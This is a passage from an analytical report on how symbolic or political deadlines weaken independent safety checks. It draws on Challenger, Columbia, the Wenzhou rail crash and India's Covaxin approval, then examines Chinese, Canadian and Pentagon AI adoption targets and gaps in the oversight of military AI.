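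Aalo now has a chance to work in a better order. Its February plan was to run 60,000 pounds of hot sodium through a full-size copy of the plant without nuclear fuel, beginning in autumn 2026. Aalo-X would follow in early 2027 and raise its power in steps, with engineers checking the results at each one. Trump's order sets no date for full power, so the company can postpone it if the sodium tests go badly.

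## Does an independent safety check remove the danger?

When a leader has promised a date, defenders of the programme often answer safety concerns by arguing that the date is harmless as long as a separate body with no stake in it must approve the launch and can refuse. The American reactor programme did not meet that condition, because the department that authorised the reactors also had to deliver them by 4 July. In the American space shuttle programme, on China's railways and in India's vaccine trials, the checkers were independent to varying degrees.

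### Challenger and the State of the Union

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The night had been unusually cold, and the rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket let hot gas escape. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Managers at Marshall, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew it.

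President Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address on the day of the launch, and the crew included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, whose flight had drawn enormous publicity. A rumour spread that NASA had launched so that Reagan could speak to the crew during the address. The Presidential Commission on the accident (the Rogers Commission) found nothing to support this. Everyone who would have arranged such a link denied that there was a plan. NASA also avoided scheduling broadcasts within 48 hours of a launch, because crews needed time to adjust. The people who decided to launch swore that nobody outside the agency had pressed them. They had an obvious reason to say so, but NASA had first planned the flight for 22 January, and only a series of delays moved it to the day of the speech.

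The commissioners did find heavy pressure from NASA's own flight schedule. NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and cheap, which required frequent flights. It flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and planned 24 a year by 1990. The commissioners concluded that it could not have managed even the 15. Unlike an anniversary, this schedule created a new deadline every few weeks. Many contract workers at the launch site had worked 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen minutes before a planned launch on 6 January. Managers held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, and inspectors found damage to that shuttle's booster seals four days after the review.

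Deadlines set by the positions of the planets also weakened NASA's safety reviews. Two space probes had to leave in May or early June 1986 or wait a year for the planets to line up again. Each would ride on Centaur, a booster full of volatile propellant inside the shuttle's cargo bay. NASA had granted several safety waivers for Centaur and, in its hurry, left out improvements planned for the military version. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million to add those improvements. Safety reviewers therefore need protection from any pressing deadline, not only political ones.

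### Safety staff who were not in the room

NASA employed safety staff to catch such problems, but nobody invited them to the teleconference about the cold, and none of them sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. The Presidential Commission criticised how NASA had organised them. At Marshall and at the Kennedy launch centre, most safety staff reported to the managers whose work they checked. At headquarters, the chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

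NASA had also cut back the information that reached senior managers. On 4 July 1982, the day the shuttle finished its test flights, Reagan announced that the programme's first priority was to make it "fully operational". The next year NASA stopped requiring Marshall to report flight safety problems and trends to the shuttle's managers in Houston. Marshall's safety director, Martin Raines, had submitted the change himself, and later said that the old requirements were not productive for the operational phase. Nothing suggests that the holiday caused the change, but declaring the shuttle operational gave officials a reason to drop checks designed for an experimental machine, even though the shuttle was still experimental.

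### How damage came to seem normal

Nobody in the safety programme plotted the rise in damage to the seals in this type of booster joint. Engineers found such damage on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but more than half of the missions from the tenth flight to Challenger's last had it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened the normalisation of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains that the people involved gradually came to define something abnormal as normal. When a shuttle returned safely with a scorched seal, engineers took this as evidence that the joint could tolerate the damage, and they judged the next case by the new standard. In Vaughan's account, they were mostly following NASA's rules.

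After a flight in spring 1985, engineers found that a seal in another booster joint had eroded by 0.171 inches, when they had expected 0.070 at most. The backup seal had eroded by eight times the expected maximum. Marshall placed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying, on the next six flights. The booster manager waived it every time, and Marshall told no one outside the centre.

Vaughan's account weakens the case for relying on independent checks, because a checker who shares the engineers' assumptions may make the same mistake. Suppose a programme misses 20 percent of dangerous faults, and an outside checker misses 20 percent of the dangerous faults it examines. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent of faults get past both. But if half of the programme's mistakes come from an assumption the checker shares, the checker will miss all of those and 20 percent of the rest, so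 12 percent of faults will get past both.

Some people inside the programme did see the danger to Challenger, though. Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch after their managers had switched to supporting it, and the people who gave final approval did not know this. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, treats this emphasis on bad communication cautiously and notes that later writers mostly relied on the commission's own evidence. Still, a safety officer with no more expertise than Thiokol's engineers could have prevented the launch after hearing their objections, if the officer had the power to stop the countdown.

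### The station date and Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven astronauts. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its left wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank had hit a booster on another shuttle. NASA flew two more missions, including Columbia's, before its engineers had finished explaining why that piece came off.

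NASA was determined to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. After large cost overruns, the White House and Congress had in effect put the station programme on probation, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. NASA had to show that it could keep to a schedule, or it might not get the rest of the station it wanted. In a passage quoted by WSWS (2003), a socialist news site, the board found that NASA's new managers saw an on-time launch as an endorsement of their approach and dismissed warnings about the date.

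The Node 2 deadline was largely symbolic, since the module flew in October 2007 and the station survived the delay. WSWS suggests that the Bush administration wanted the launch early in the 2004 election campaign, but this is only an inference from the timing.

Managers had a screen saver that counted down to the launch. Steven Wallace, a member of the board, said there was a line between building morale and applying another subtle form of pressure, according to SpaceRef. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) reports that Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, said every manager had denied any schedule pressure, while ordinary workers all reported a lot of it. A checker who spoke only to managers would have found no schedule pressure. The board cautiously concluded that the date might have subtly affected how managers dealt with the foam, and it was probably right.

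The board called for an independent technical authority whose engineers would set the shuttle's technical requirements, approve every exception and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund them directly, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Giving them the power to define an anomaly follows closely from Vaughan's argument. She largely wrote the chapter of the board's report on the parallels with Challenger, so the report is not separate confirmation of her theory.

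In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because they thought its fuel tank could still shed dangerous foam. They had seen the data and made their dissent public, but they could not stop the launch. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, heard their objections and overruled them. He argued partly that more delay would create schedule pressure later, since the shuttle was due to retire in 2010. The two officials accepted his decision because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if foam damaged Discovery. Bad weather then delayed the launch from 1 July to 4 July, so it fell on Independence Day by chance. Discovery returned safely.

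### The Wenzhou collision

China's Railway Ministry planned, bought, approved and ran its own lines. Osnos (2012), in *Boss Rail*, calls the ministry "its own regulator, virtually unsupervised". When Zhao Jian, a transport professor in Beijing, publicly objected to the pace of building, the minister, Liu Zhijun, summoned him and advised him to keep quiet.

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Lightning had blown a fuse in the signalling equipment, which then showed a green light for a stretch of track where a train had stopped. A dispatcher who was handling at least ten trains in the storm sent the next one forward.

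The trains collided on the Ningbo–Wenzhou line, although people often connect the crash with the Beijing–Shanghai line. The government had opened the Beijing–Shanghai line three weeks earlier for the Communist Party's 90th anniversary, after cutting a year from the construction schedule. The Ningbo–Wenzhou signalling had entered use in September 2009, according to Beijing Review, just before the 60th anniversary of the People's Republic on 1 October. The timing is suggestive but does not show that officials chose the date for the anniversary.

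The anniversary is also a poor explanation for the faulty signal, because the worst mistakes came earlier. Osnos reports that a state-owned company developed the equipment over six months from June 2007, and that it passed inspection in 2008. The equipment also won first prize in the industry's awards for new technology that year. According to Han (2012), the official investigators found that the design institute had not set up a formal development team or tested the equipment properly, and that the ministry had allowed it to be installed before it was sufficiently tested.

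Li, Tang and colleagues report in *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents* that the institute belonged to the company that was supposed to supervise it, and that another of the company's subsidiaries made the equipment. Everyone responsible for checking the signal therefore worked either for its supplier or for the ministry that wanted the line.

The investigators blamed 54 people, design flaws, sloppy management and a poor response to the lightning. They were less definite about haste, but they discussed whether rapid construction might have contributed to the faults in the safety systems, according to Railway Gazette. According to *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012), the government went further and admitted that it had expanded the network too quickly. Sheng Guangzu, who had replaced Liu as minister,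 said that railway builders had blindly compressed their schedules. New Tang Dynasty Television (2011), a broadcaster hostile to Beijing, quoted a former railway engineer who thought this went beyond the official findings. There is good evidence that the general pace of building contributed to the crash, but little evidence that any particular anniversary did.

The Beijing to Shanghai line may have contributed indirectly to the crash near Wenzhou. It suffered delays and power failures in its first weeks, and a ministry manager told Osnos that superiors had warned high-speed rail staff that more delays would affect their bonuses. Wang Mengshu, the deputy head of the investigating committee, said that the maintenance staff on the night of the crash "didn't dare" to stop the trains. If both accounts are right, embarrassment about the anniversary line could have made workers elsewhere less willing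 to halt traffic. But the warning about bonuses comes from one unnamed source, and nobody has shown that it influenced the staff near Wenzhou.

The World Bank (2012) argued that building infrastructure quickly also has financial, economic and social benefits, if it is built well. One of its specialists, Gerald Ollivier, told Osnos that Chinese road accidents killed as many people every five or six hours as high-speed trains had in four years. If new lines take people off the roads, opening the whole network a year late could lead to more deaths than the Wenzhou crash did. This is a good reason to build railways quickly, but testing one signal properly would probably have taken much less than a year.

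After the crash, the government controlled what the public could learn. The propaganda department told editors not to question or elaborate on the story. *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (Claims Journal, 2011) reports that the 20 November deadline for the investigators' report passed with little explanation. *China's Awkward Quest for Bullet Train Technology* (Knowledge at Wharton) reports that the ministry's own review that September had already found nearly 170 problems with high-speed trains, so its engineers could evidently find faults when they were required to look for them.

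In a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Dong (2012) recommended a separate train safety authority at the highest level. In 2013 the government abolished the ministry and gave regulation and operation to different bodies. The separation is still incomplete. Under rules the Ministry of Transport (2026) issued in June, the builder and the operator organise the main checks before a line opens, and the operator also arranges the final safety assessment. The railway regulator supervises the process.

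### A vaccine for Independence Day

On 2 July 2020 Balram Bhargava, head of the Indian Council of Medical Research, wrote to 12 hospitals that were about to test Covaxin, a Covid-19 vaccine. His council had developed it with an Indian company, Bharat Biotech. He envisaged launching the vaccine by 15 August, India's Independence Day, once all trials were complete. He told the hospitals to start enrolling volunteers by 7 July and warned that he would take non-compliance very seriously.

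The timetable was impossible. Volunteers in the first phase received two doses 14 days apart, and researchers measured their antibodies two weeks after the second. For someone who joined on 7 July, that measurement would come on 4 August, leaving 11 days before the deadline for larger trials that normally take months. The public registry listed the trial's duration as 15 months.

Bhargava's warning put pressure on the hospitals' ethics committees, which exist to protect volunteers and must approve a trial before it begins. The letter leaked almost at once, and scientists protested. On 4 July the council said it had only wanted to cut red tape. The next day the Indian Academy of Sciences called the timetable unreasonable and unprecedented.

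The council dropped the deadline, and on 15 August Prime Minister Narendra Modi could say only that three vaccines were in testing. The protest probably helped. The trials could not have finished by then anyway, but the government could have launched the vaccine without waiting for them. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine that week after testing it on 76 people.

In January 2021 India's drug regulator faced a harder decision, with no holiday deadline. Its September guidance said that a Covid-19 vaccine should be at least 50 percent effective in a large trial. Covaxin's large trial had begun in November and had no efficacy results yet. On 1 January the regulator's expert committee told the company to speed up recruitment and suggested an early analysis of the results. On 2 January the same committee recommended approval, and the regulator announced it the next day. The company had supplied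 more data, including results from monkeys, but still could not show that the vaccine protected people.

This too was premature fielding by the regulator's own standard. There was a respectable case for approving Covaxin, since people were dying, new variants were spreading and the vaccine had looked safe in smaller trials. But on the same day the regulator approved the AstraZeneca vaccine, which had efficacy results from abroad, and India had far fewer new cases than in September. Waiting for Covaxin's first results would have taken only until March. National pride in a home-grown vaccine may explain the hurry, but there is no proof that anyone pressured the committee.

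Covaxin's efficacy was about 81 percent in the first results and about 78 percent in the final ones. The committee was right about the vaccine, but it could not have known that in January. The early approval also made some people trust the vaccine less. When vaccinations began, doctors at a large Delhi hospital asked for the AstraZeneca vaccine instead.

### What a checker needs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) successfully resisted a political deadline in 2020. President Trump had suggested that a Covid-19 vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. The FDA wanted companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose, which made approval by then almost impossible. The White House held up the guidance containing this requirement, so on 6 October the FDA published the requirement in papers for its outside advisers, and the White House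 gave way. The vaccines turned out to work very well, so the requirement may have led to some deaths, but it probably delayed approval by only a few weeks.

| Checker | Could it see the data? | Could it stop the launch? | Could it go public? | Source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA safety staff, 1986 | Partly | No | Not in practice | The managers they reported to |
| NASA's two senior checkers, 2006 | Yes | No | Yes | The shuttle's retirement date |
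| China's Railway Ministry, 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own building programme |
| Indian ethics committees, July 2020 | Yes | At their own hospital | With some risk | The vaccine's co-developer |
| India's expert committee, January 2021 | Yes, but without efficacy results | In practice, yes | Through its minutes | Unclear |
| FDA, October 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The White House |

A safety checker needs the power to stop a launch, but the Railway Ministry and India's expert committee both had that power and did not use it. The ministry was checking a project it wanted to finish. A checker also needs its own budget and superiors who gain nothing from meeting the deadline. Even that may not be enough, since drug reviewers seem to hurry in December without anyone pressing them.

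Publicity probably made the biggest difference when a government wanted to meet a symbolic deadline. It helped end the Independence Day plan in India and let the FDA keep its two-month rule. Publicity works best if the safety reviewer publishes its standard before the results arrive, because people can then see whether the reviewer follows it. India's regulator had published its standard in advance but still departed from it when approving Covaxin, so publishing a standard makes abandoning it more embarrassing but does not prevent it.

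These cases cannot show how often independent checks work, because a launch that a checker quietly postpones may leave only a line in the minutes. Regulators could help by publishing every request to approve something by a particular date, along with their answers.

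## What national AI targets demand and what has happened under them

Most national AI targets are for adoption, so regulators have no single launch to approve or postpone. Some governments have also set dates for building computers, fielding military systems or reaching a level of strength in AI that nobody has publicly defined.

| Target | What it asks for | Date | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
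| China: AI devices and agents reach over 70 percent penetration, then over 90 percent | Use | 2027, then 2030 | 2030 ends a five-year plan |
| Canada: 60 percent of businesses use AI | Use | 2034 | None obvious |
| China: 300 exaflops of computing capacity | Construction | 2025 | End of a five-year plan |
| Canada: a public AI supercomputer | Construction | 2031 | Five years after the strategy |
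| United States: first demonstrations of seven military AI projects | Fielding | July 2026 | Six months after the order |
| United States: newest commercial models available to the military | Fielding | 30 days after each release | Follows the companies' releases |
| China: the army's "centenary goal" | Capability | 2027 | 100 years since its founding |

The Chinese army's deadline marks an anniversary, and the 2025 and 2030 deadlines follow planning cycles. The others are harder to classify. Canada's 2034 deadline matches no anniversary or election, but missing it by a month would harm nobody. The Pentagon's six-month deadline is a round number that does not depend on the state of any project, although American officials would say that every month of delay helps an enemy.

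### China's AI Plus policy

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative*. The policy, known as AI Plus, covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Under its targets, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 AI should support the Communist Party's older goal of "basically realizing socialist modernization", which makes that date political too.

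The target does not define penetration. It could mean the share of new phones and computers that have AI features, the share of all phones and computers in use that have them, or the share of people who use an agent. Suppose people replace their phones every four years and every phone sold from today has AI features. The share of sales is 100 percent immediately, but the share of phones in use reaches only 50 percent after two years, and many owners may never use the features. An official who chose to count sales could truthfully report that the target had been met.

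The nearest official figure is the China Internet Network Information Center's estimate that 602 million people, or 42.8 percent of the population, were using generative AI in December 2025, up from 249 million a year earlier. Although it counts people rather than devices or agents, it suggests that 70 percent by the end of 2027 is ambitious but not absurd. This matters because Soviet managers and Chinese officials lied most when their targets were far beyond what they could achieve. There is no good evidence so far that anyone has falsified AI Plus figures, and falsification would be hard to prove without a definition of what is being counted.

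### Data centres without customers

China's construction targets have a worse record. In October 2023 six government bodies set a goal of 300 exaflops of national computing capacity by 2025, the last year of the previous five-year plan. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The headline figure measured installed capacity, so idle data centres counted as much as busy ones.

Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, says local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often ignoring whether the local grid could supply them or anyone wanted the capacity. She was writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments from Stanford University. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that local governments and companies announced more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and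 2024. It cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was unused.

The 80 percent is a rough figure from people in the industry, and officials' targets were only one cause. Private investors with little experience of AI also built data centres, hoping to rent out scarce chips. Many of the buildings were suited to training new models, but demand then moved towards running existing ones. Still, Schaefer's account is plausible, because China's patent targets had a similar effect. The data centres exist, so the result was waste rather than false reporting, and idle data centres pose little danger.

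In July 2025 Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's leader, asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Three days after the State Council published AI Plus, Zhang Kailin, an official of the national planning commission, warned regions against disorderly competition and following the crowd. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for orderly construction of computing infrastructure. Schaefer reads this as an attempt by the central government to regain control over where data centres are built.

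### DeepSeek in hospitals and government offices

In early 2025 hospitals and local governments across China hurried to install models from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. DeepSeek had released its R1 model on 20 January, and anyone could download it free and run it on their own computers. By February the Futian district of Shenzhen was using 70 DeepSeek-based "digital employees" to process official documents and requests from the public. By the spring more than 300 hospitals had begun using the company's models, some to help with diagnosis.

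Tien Yin Wong, an eye specialist at Tsinghua University, and three colleagues asked in the medical journal *JAMA* that April whether this was "too fast, too soon". They warned that the models could give plausible but wrong answers, and that doctors might rely on them too much. They also pointed out that a hospital running the software on its own machines becomes responsible for keeping it secure, which many hospitals are poorly equipped to do. The article did not report injuries to patients. In February, health insurance officials in Hunan province had already told online hospitals not to let AI generate prescriptions automatically.

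In the Chinese evidence, these installations come closest to premature fielding, but it is unclear whether the hospitals skipped any required test. China requires approval for diagnostic software, and companies must register chatbots offered to the public after checks that largely concern political and other forbidden content. Neither rule seems to cover a general-purpose model that a doctor consults in a hospital, in which case the hospitals had no required safety test to skip.

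The AI Plus targets cannot have caused the rush, since the State Council published them about six months after it began. "AI Plus" had been an official slogan since March 2024, but without percentage targets. Xi met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at a televised meeting with business leaders on 17 February 2025, showing officials that the company was in favour. DeepSeek's models were also free and good, and many Chinese hospitals have too few doctors. Political approval and a useful product were apparently enough to start a rush without a deadline.

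The targets could still prolong such behaviour. An official who needs a higher penetration rate by 2027 has a reason to count every installation, whether or not anyone uses it. In October 2025 the internet regulator and the planning commission issued guidance on AI models in government that warned against "digital formalism", meaning systems that exist mainly for show. It said counties should generally use models and computing power set up by higher levels of government instead of building their own. The guidance suggests some officials had been installing models to look modern, although it does not show how common this was.

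### A direction or a quota

Many specialists on China would object to treating AI Plus as a quota. Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, argues in the DigiChina collection that five-year plans long ago became "high-level guidance", which officials can carry out flexibly. Ben Murphy, who manages translations of Chinese policy at Georgetown University, says the new plan has many aspirations but few specifics. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan. That increase shows how much the leadership cares about AI, but not what happens to an official whose district falls short.

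On this view, the missing definition of penetration is deliberate or at least harmless. Beijing wants banks, ministries and companies to move in the same direction, and a number makes that direction easy to remember. Chinese planners also tend to set some targets low enough to beat. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, describes the country's clean energy plans as underpromising and overdelivering. People who expect to beat a target easily have no reason to cheat or cut a test short.

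This describes the central plan well, but is less accurate about what happens below it. The local officials in Schaefer's account were trying to meet regional targets and performance indicators, which turn a direction from Beijing into a city quota. Their promotions depend partly on visible results, and when a target is vague, each city can choose the measure that makes it look best. The best evidence would be the indicators that provinces and cities use to judge their officials under AI Plus. If those include penetration rates, with consequences for missing them, the plan works as a quota, regardless of intent.

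China's approach to regulation also affects how much harm a rush could do. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, notes in the same collection that the new plan endorses "trigger-based regulation", in which regulators let a technology spread and step in once a concrete risk appears. She says China has treated generative AI in a similarly permissive way. By contrast, regulators created limited trial zones for self-driving cars and wrote rules gradually. An adoption target is more dangerous under trigger-based regulation, because regulators may not learn of a risk until someone has been injured.

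### The Chinese army's centenary

The Chinese Communist Party announced in October 2020 a "centenary goal" for the People's Liberation Army to achieve in 2027. The army dates its founding to 1 August 1927. Official statements since the announcement have called for faster development of "intelligentised" forces, the Chinese term for forces that rely heavily on AI. The party has not published a list of what the army must be able to do by the anniversary.

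Much of what people say about the date is inference from outside. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had told the army to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan successfully, though he added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade. He was citing intelligence that outsiders cannot check. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported an American intelligence assessment that corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel. If that is true, somebody falsely certified that those weapons worked, but nothing in the report connects this to the anniversary or to AI. There is no public evidence that the army has fielded an AI system early to meet the date.

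### Canada's 60 percent

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, released a national strategy called AI for All on 4 June 2026. Osler's *What Canada’s ambitious AI strategy means for business* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives its main aims as $200 billion in growth, 250,000 AI-related jobs and a rise in AI adoption from 12 to 60 percent by 2034. The strategy also promises a public AI supercomputer by 2031, according to New Space Economy.

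Three days before the target was published, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Draft AI strategy targets major boost to business adoption and public education* that the government wanted half of the country's firms to use AI by 2030. Adoption was 12 percent in 2025, so that goal would have required a gain of nearly eight percentage points a year. The published goal requires about five, and at that pace adoption would reach 39 percent in 2030. The government had never announced the earlier figure, so the change does not count as narrowing a milestone. If anything, it suggests that someone considered what was feasible.

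An increase of five percentage points a year may be achievable. In the United States, a Census Bureau survey put AI adoption at 19.5 percent of companies in May 2026, Fortune (2026) reports. The rate had just fallen slightly, but the survey suggested it would reach 22.7 percent within six months. Among companies with more than 250 employees, it was 36.1 percent. Canada's 2034 target for all firms is therefore well above the current adoption rate among large American companies.

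The 12 percent counts businesses that used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, according to Onepoint's *Key Takeaways from Canada’s “AI for All” Strategy*. A plumber who uses a chatbot only to write emails might reasonably answer no to the survey question. If a later survey asked about any use of AI, the same plumber would answer yes, and the rate would jump even though the business hadn't changed. Canada could prevent this by committing now to keep the same question until 2034.

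*We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates* (2026), an editorial published by the Canadian Science Policy Centre, objects to having an adoption goal at all. It calls the target "made for the headlines" and doubts the implied promise that productivity and jobs will follow once enough firms adopt AI. The criticism is fair, because a firm counts as an adopter whether AI doubles its output or wastes its money. A defender could answer that economic growth in 2034 will depend on many things besides AI, so a government that set only a growth target would not know whether its AI policy had worked. It can at least measure adoption every year. An adoption target would better address the criticism if the survey also covered what AI had done for firms and whether they had stopped using it.

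There is no evidence of premature fielding or false reporting in Canada, but the strategy is only six months old. The target probably has little influence on decisions, since few of the ministers who set it will be in office in 2034. Subsidies are more likely than the deadline to cause problems. Hemmadi reported that the draft included them, and a firm paid to adopt AI may install something it does not need, much as Chinese companies applied for patents that were not worth keeping. Osler describes Canada's approach to regulating AI as targeted rather than comprehensive, so most firms will probably not need approval before they start.

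### The Pentagon's wartime timetable

Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, set much shorter deadlines in a memo of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. The memo's seven "pace-setting projects" include drone swarms, AI agents for planning and running battles, and GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial AI models. Each project had to hold a first demonstration by its intended users within six months. New models from AI companies should reach the forces within 30 days of public release.

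Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Putting a system into use after the board has waived a required test would be premature fielding, even though the waiver is legal.

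The argument for speed is stronger for AI models than for most weapons. If a company releases a new model every two months and a full check takes three, soldiers will always be one or two versions behind. If the check takes one month, they will have the latest version half the time. Newer models are usually more capable, and some are more reliable, so using an old model can also carry risks. But the 30-day limit is tied to the companies' release dates, not to how long a proper test takes. The department could ease this conflict by testing models before their public release, if the companies agreed.

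Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that the strategy would succeed because it drew on seven years of lessons from Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in images and video (Stanley, 2026). That experience is relevant to some of the seven projects, but less so to chatbots and agents, which work very differently.

The Pentagon announced Agent Network, the battle-planning project, two weeks before the six-month deadline of 9 July. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that its agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. In January, troops in Florida had already sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, towards a column of inflatable tanks, the Potomac Officers Club reports. Officials called it the first "kinetic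 drone swarm on U.S. soil". The swarm was small, but Hegseth had asked only for a first demonstration. A team can meet such a deadline safely by attempting something small, as with the reactors that reached criticality without producing heat. The risk comes later, if commanders start relying on a system because it has been demonstrated.

The department has continued to set deadlines. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November 2026 set a target of 1 October 2027 for the new command to begin operating. That date is the first day of a budget year, which makes it a plan-cycle deadline, though for an organisation rather than a particular weapon.

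### A late chatbot

In at least one case, the Pentagon accepted a delay rather than skip security testing. When it introduced GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes ChatGPT's arrival to "months of security testing". Claude has not been added because its maker, Anthropic, wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded unrestricted lawful use.

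*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both products passed the standard for sensitive unclassified data. This is encouraging, but the standard tests whether a system keeps data safe, not whether its answers are right. For travel forms and routine paperwork, a wrong answer usually does little harm. The standard would be little help in judging whether a model should help choose targets, and officials plan to extend the newest models to secret and top-secret networks.

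Officials have given conflicting figures for the use of GenAI.mil. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the 1.5 million as daily users. In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the site and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher figure, also from an official count. The number of people who used the site in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used it, so 2 million in a week and 1.7 million ever cannot both be right for the same date.

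Careless counting is the most likely explanation, and nobody has shown that an official inflated a figure on purpose. But project leaders have a reason to do so, because under Hegseth's memo future funding depends mainly on measures of use and of impact on the mission, and use is much easier to count. The half million frequent users are probably the most informative figure, though even they may be using the site for work that did not need it. In September, Stanley told the same conference that it scared him to see AI "put into everything", mainly because there is too little computing power to run it all.

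### Unfinished oversight

*Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by Congress's auditors, the GAO, examines the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which it calls Responsible AI. In 2022 the Pentagon set out 64 tasks for this, such as developing tools and procedures for each stage of a system's life. It expected the work to speed up adoption, because people are quicker to use systems they trust.

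By April 2026 the Pentagon had completed 35 of the 64 tasks in its oversight plan, or 55 percent. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), it had aimed to finish 56 percent by the end of the 2024 budget year, 76 percent by the end of 2025 and 84 percent by the end of 2026. It was still just short of the 2024 target about a year and a half after that deadline, and was meanwhile setting new deadlines to speed up its AI work.

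The office in charge of this work had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department said it could have helped with problems they had during that time. The council still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the audit at length. The auditors recommended writing a charter and dealing with the staff shortage, and the Pentagon accepted both recommendations.

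Hegseth's deadlines did not cause most of this. The council stopped meeting more than a year before his memo, and officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. But the deadlines make the gaps matter more, because more systems are arriving and the same few people have to help check them. Senior officials also may not hear that a project is unreliable, though they will hear quickly if it is slow. Hegseth wanted measures of deployment speed within 30 days, and Air University quotes him promising at least monthly reports on them. For Responsible AI, the auditors found that the department counted completed tasks but had no way to measure whether the approach was working.

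The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The ten systems are a small part of the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February, and the auditors warn against generalising from them. A system could have good safety requirements that do not match the official principles. But continuous monitoring is a basic safeguard for software that may behave differently in the field, and the people responsible for a system ought to know whether it will be monitored.

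The Pentagon's director of testing, whose office advised against deploying the missile defence system in 2000, should also oversee tests of weapons that use AI. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30, though the number had risen back to 45 by September. Military Times (2026) reports that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of those removed had finished testing or been cancelled, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new equipment. Its staff told GAO that the armed services might use that route to avoid some tests.

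None of this proves that the Pentagon has fielded an AI system too early. The auditors who examined the testing office described a risk but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault. A shortage of testers makes such faults harder to find, so the lack of a confirmed case is less reassuring than it would have been when the office was fully staffed.

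## Which lessons carry over to AI

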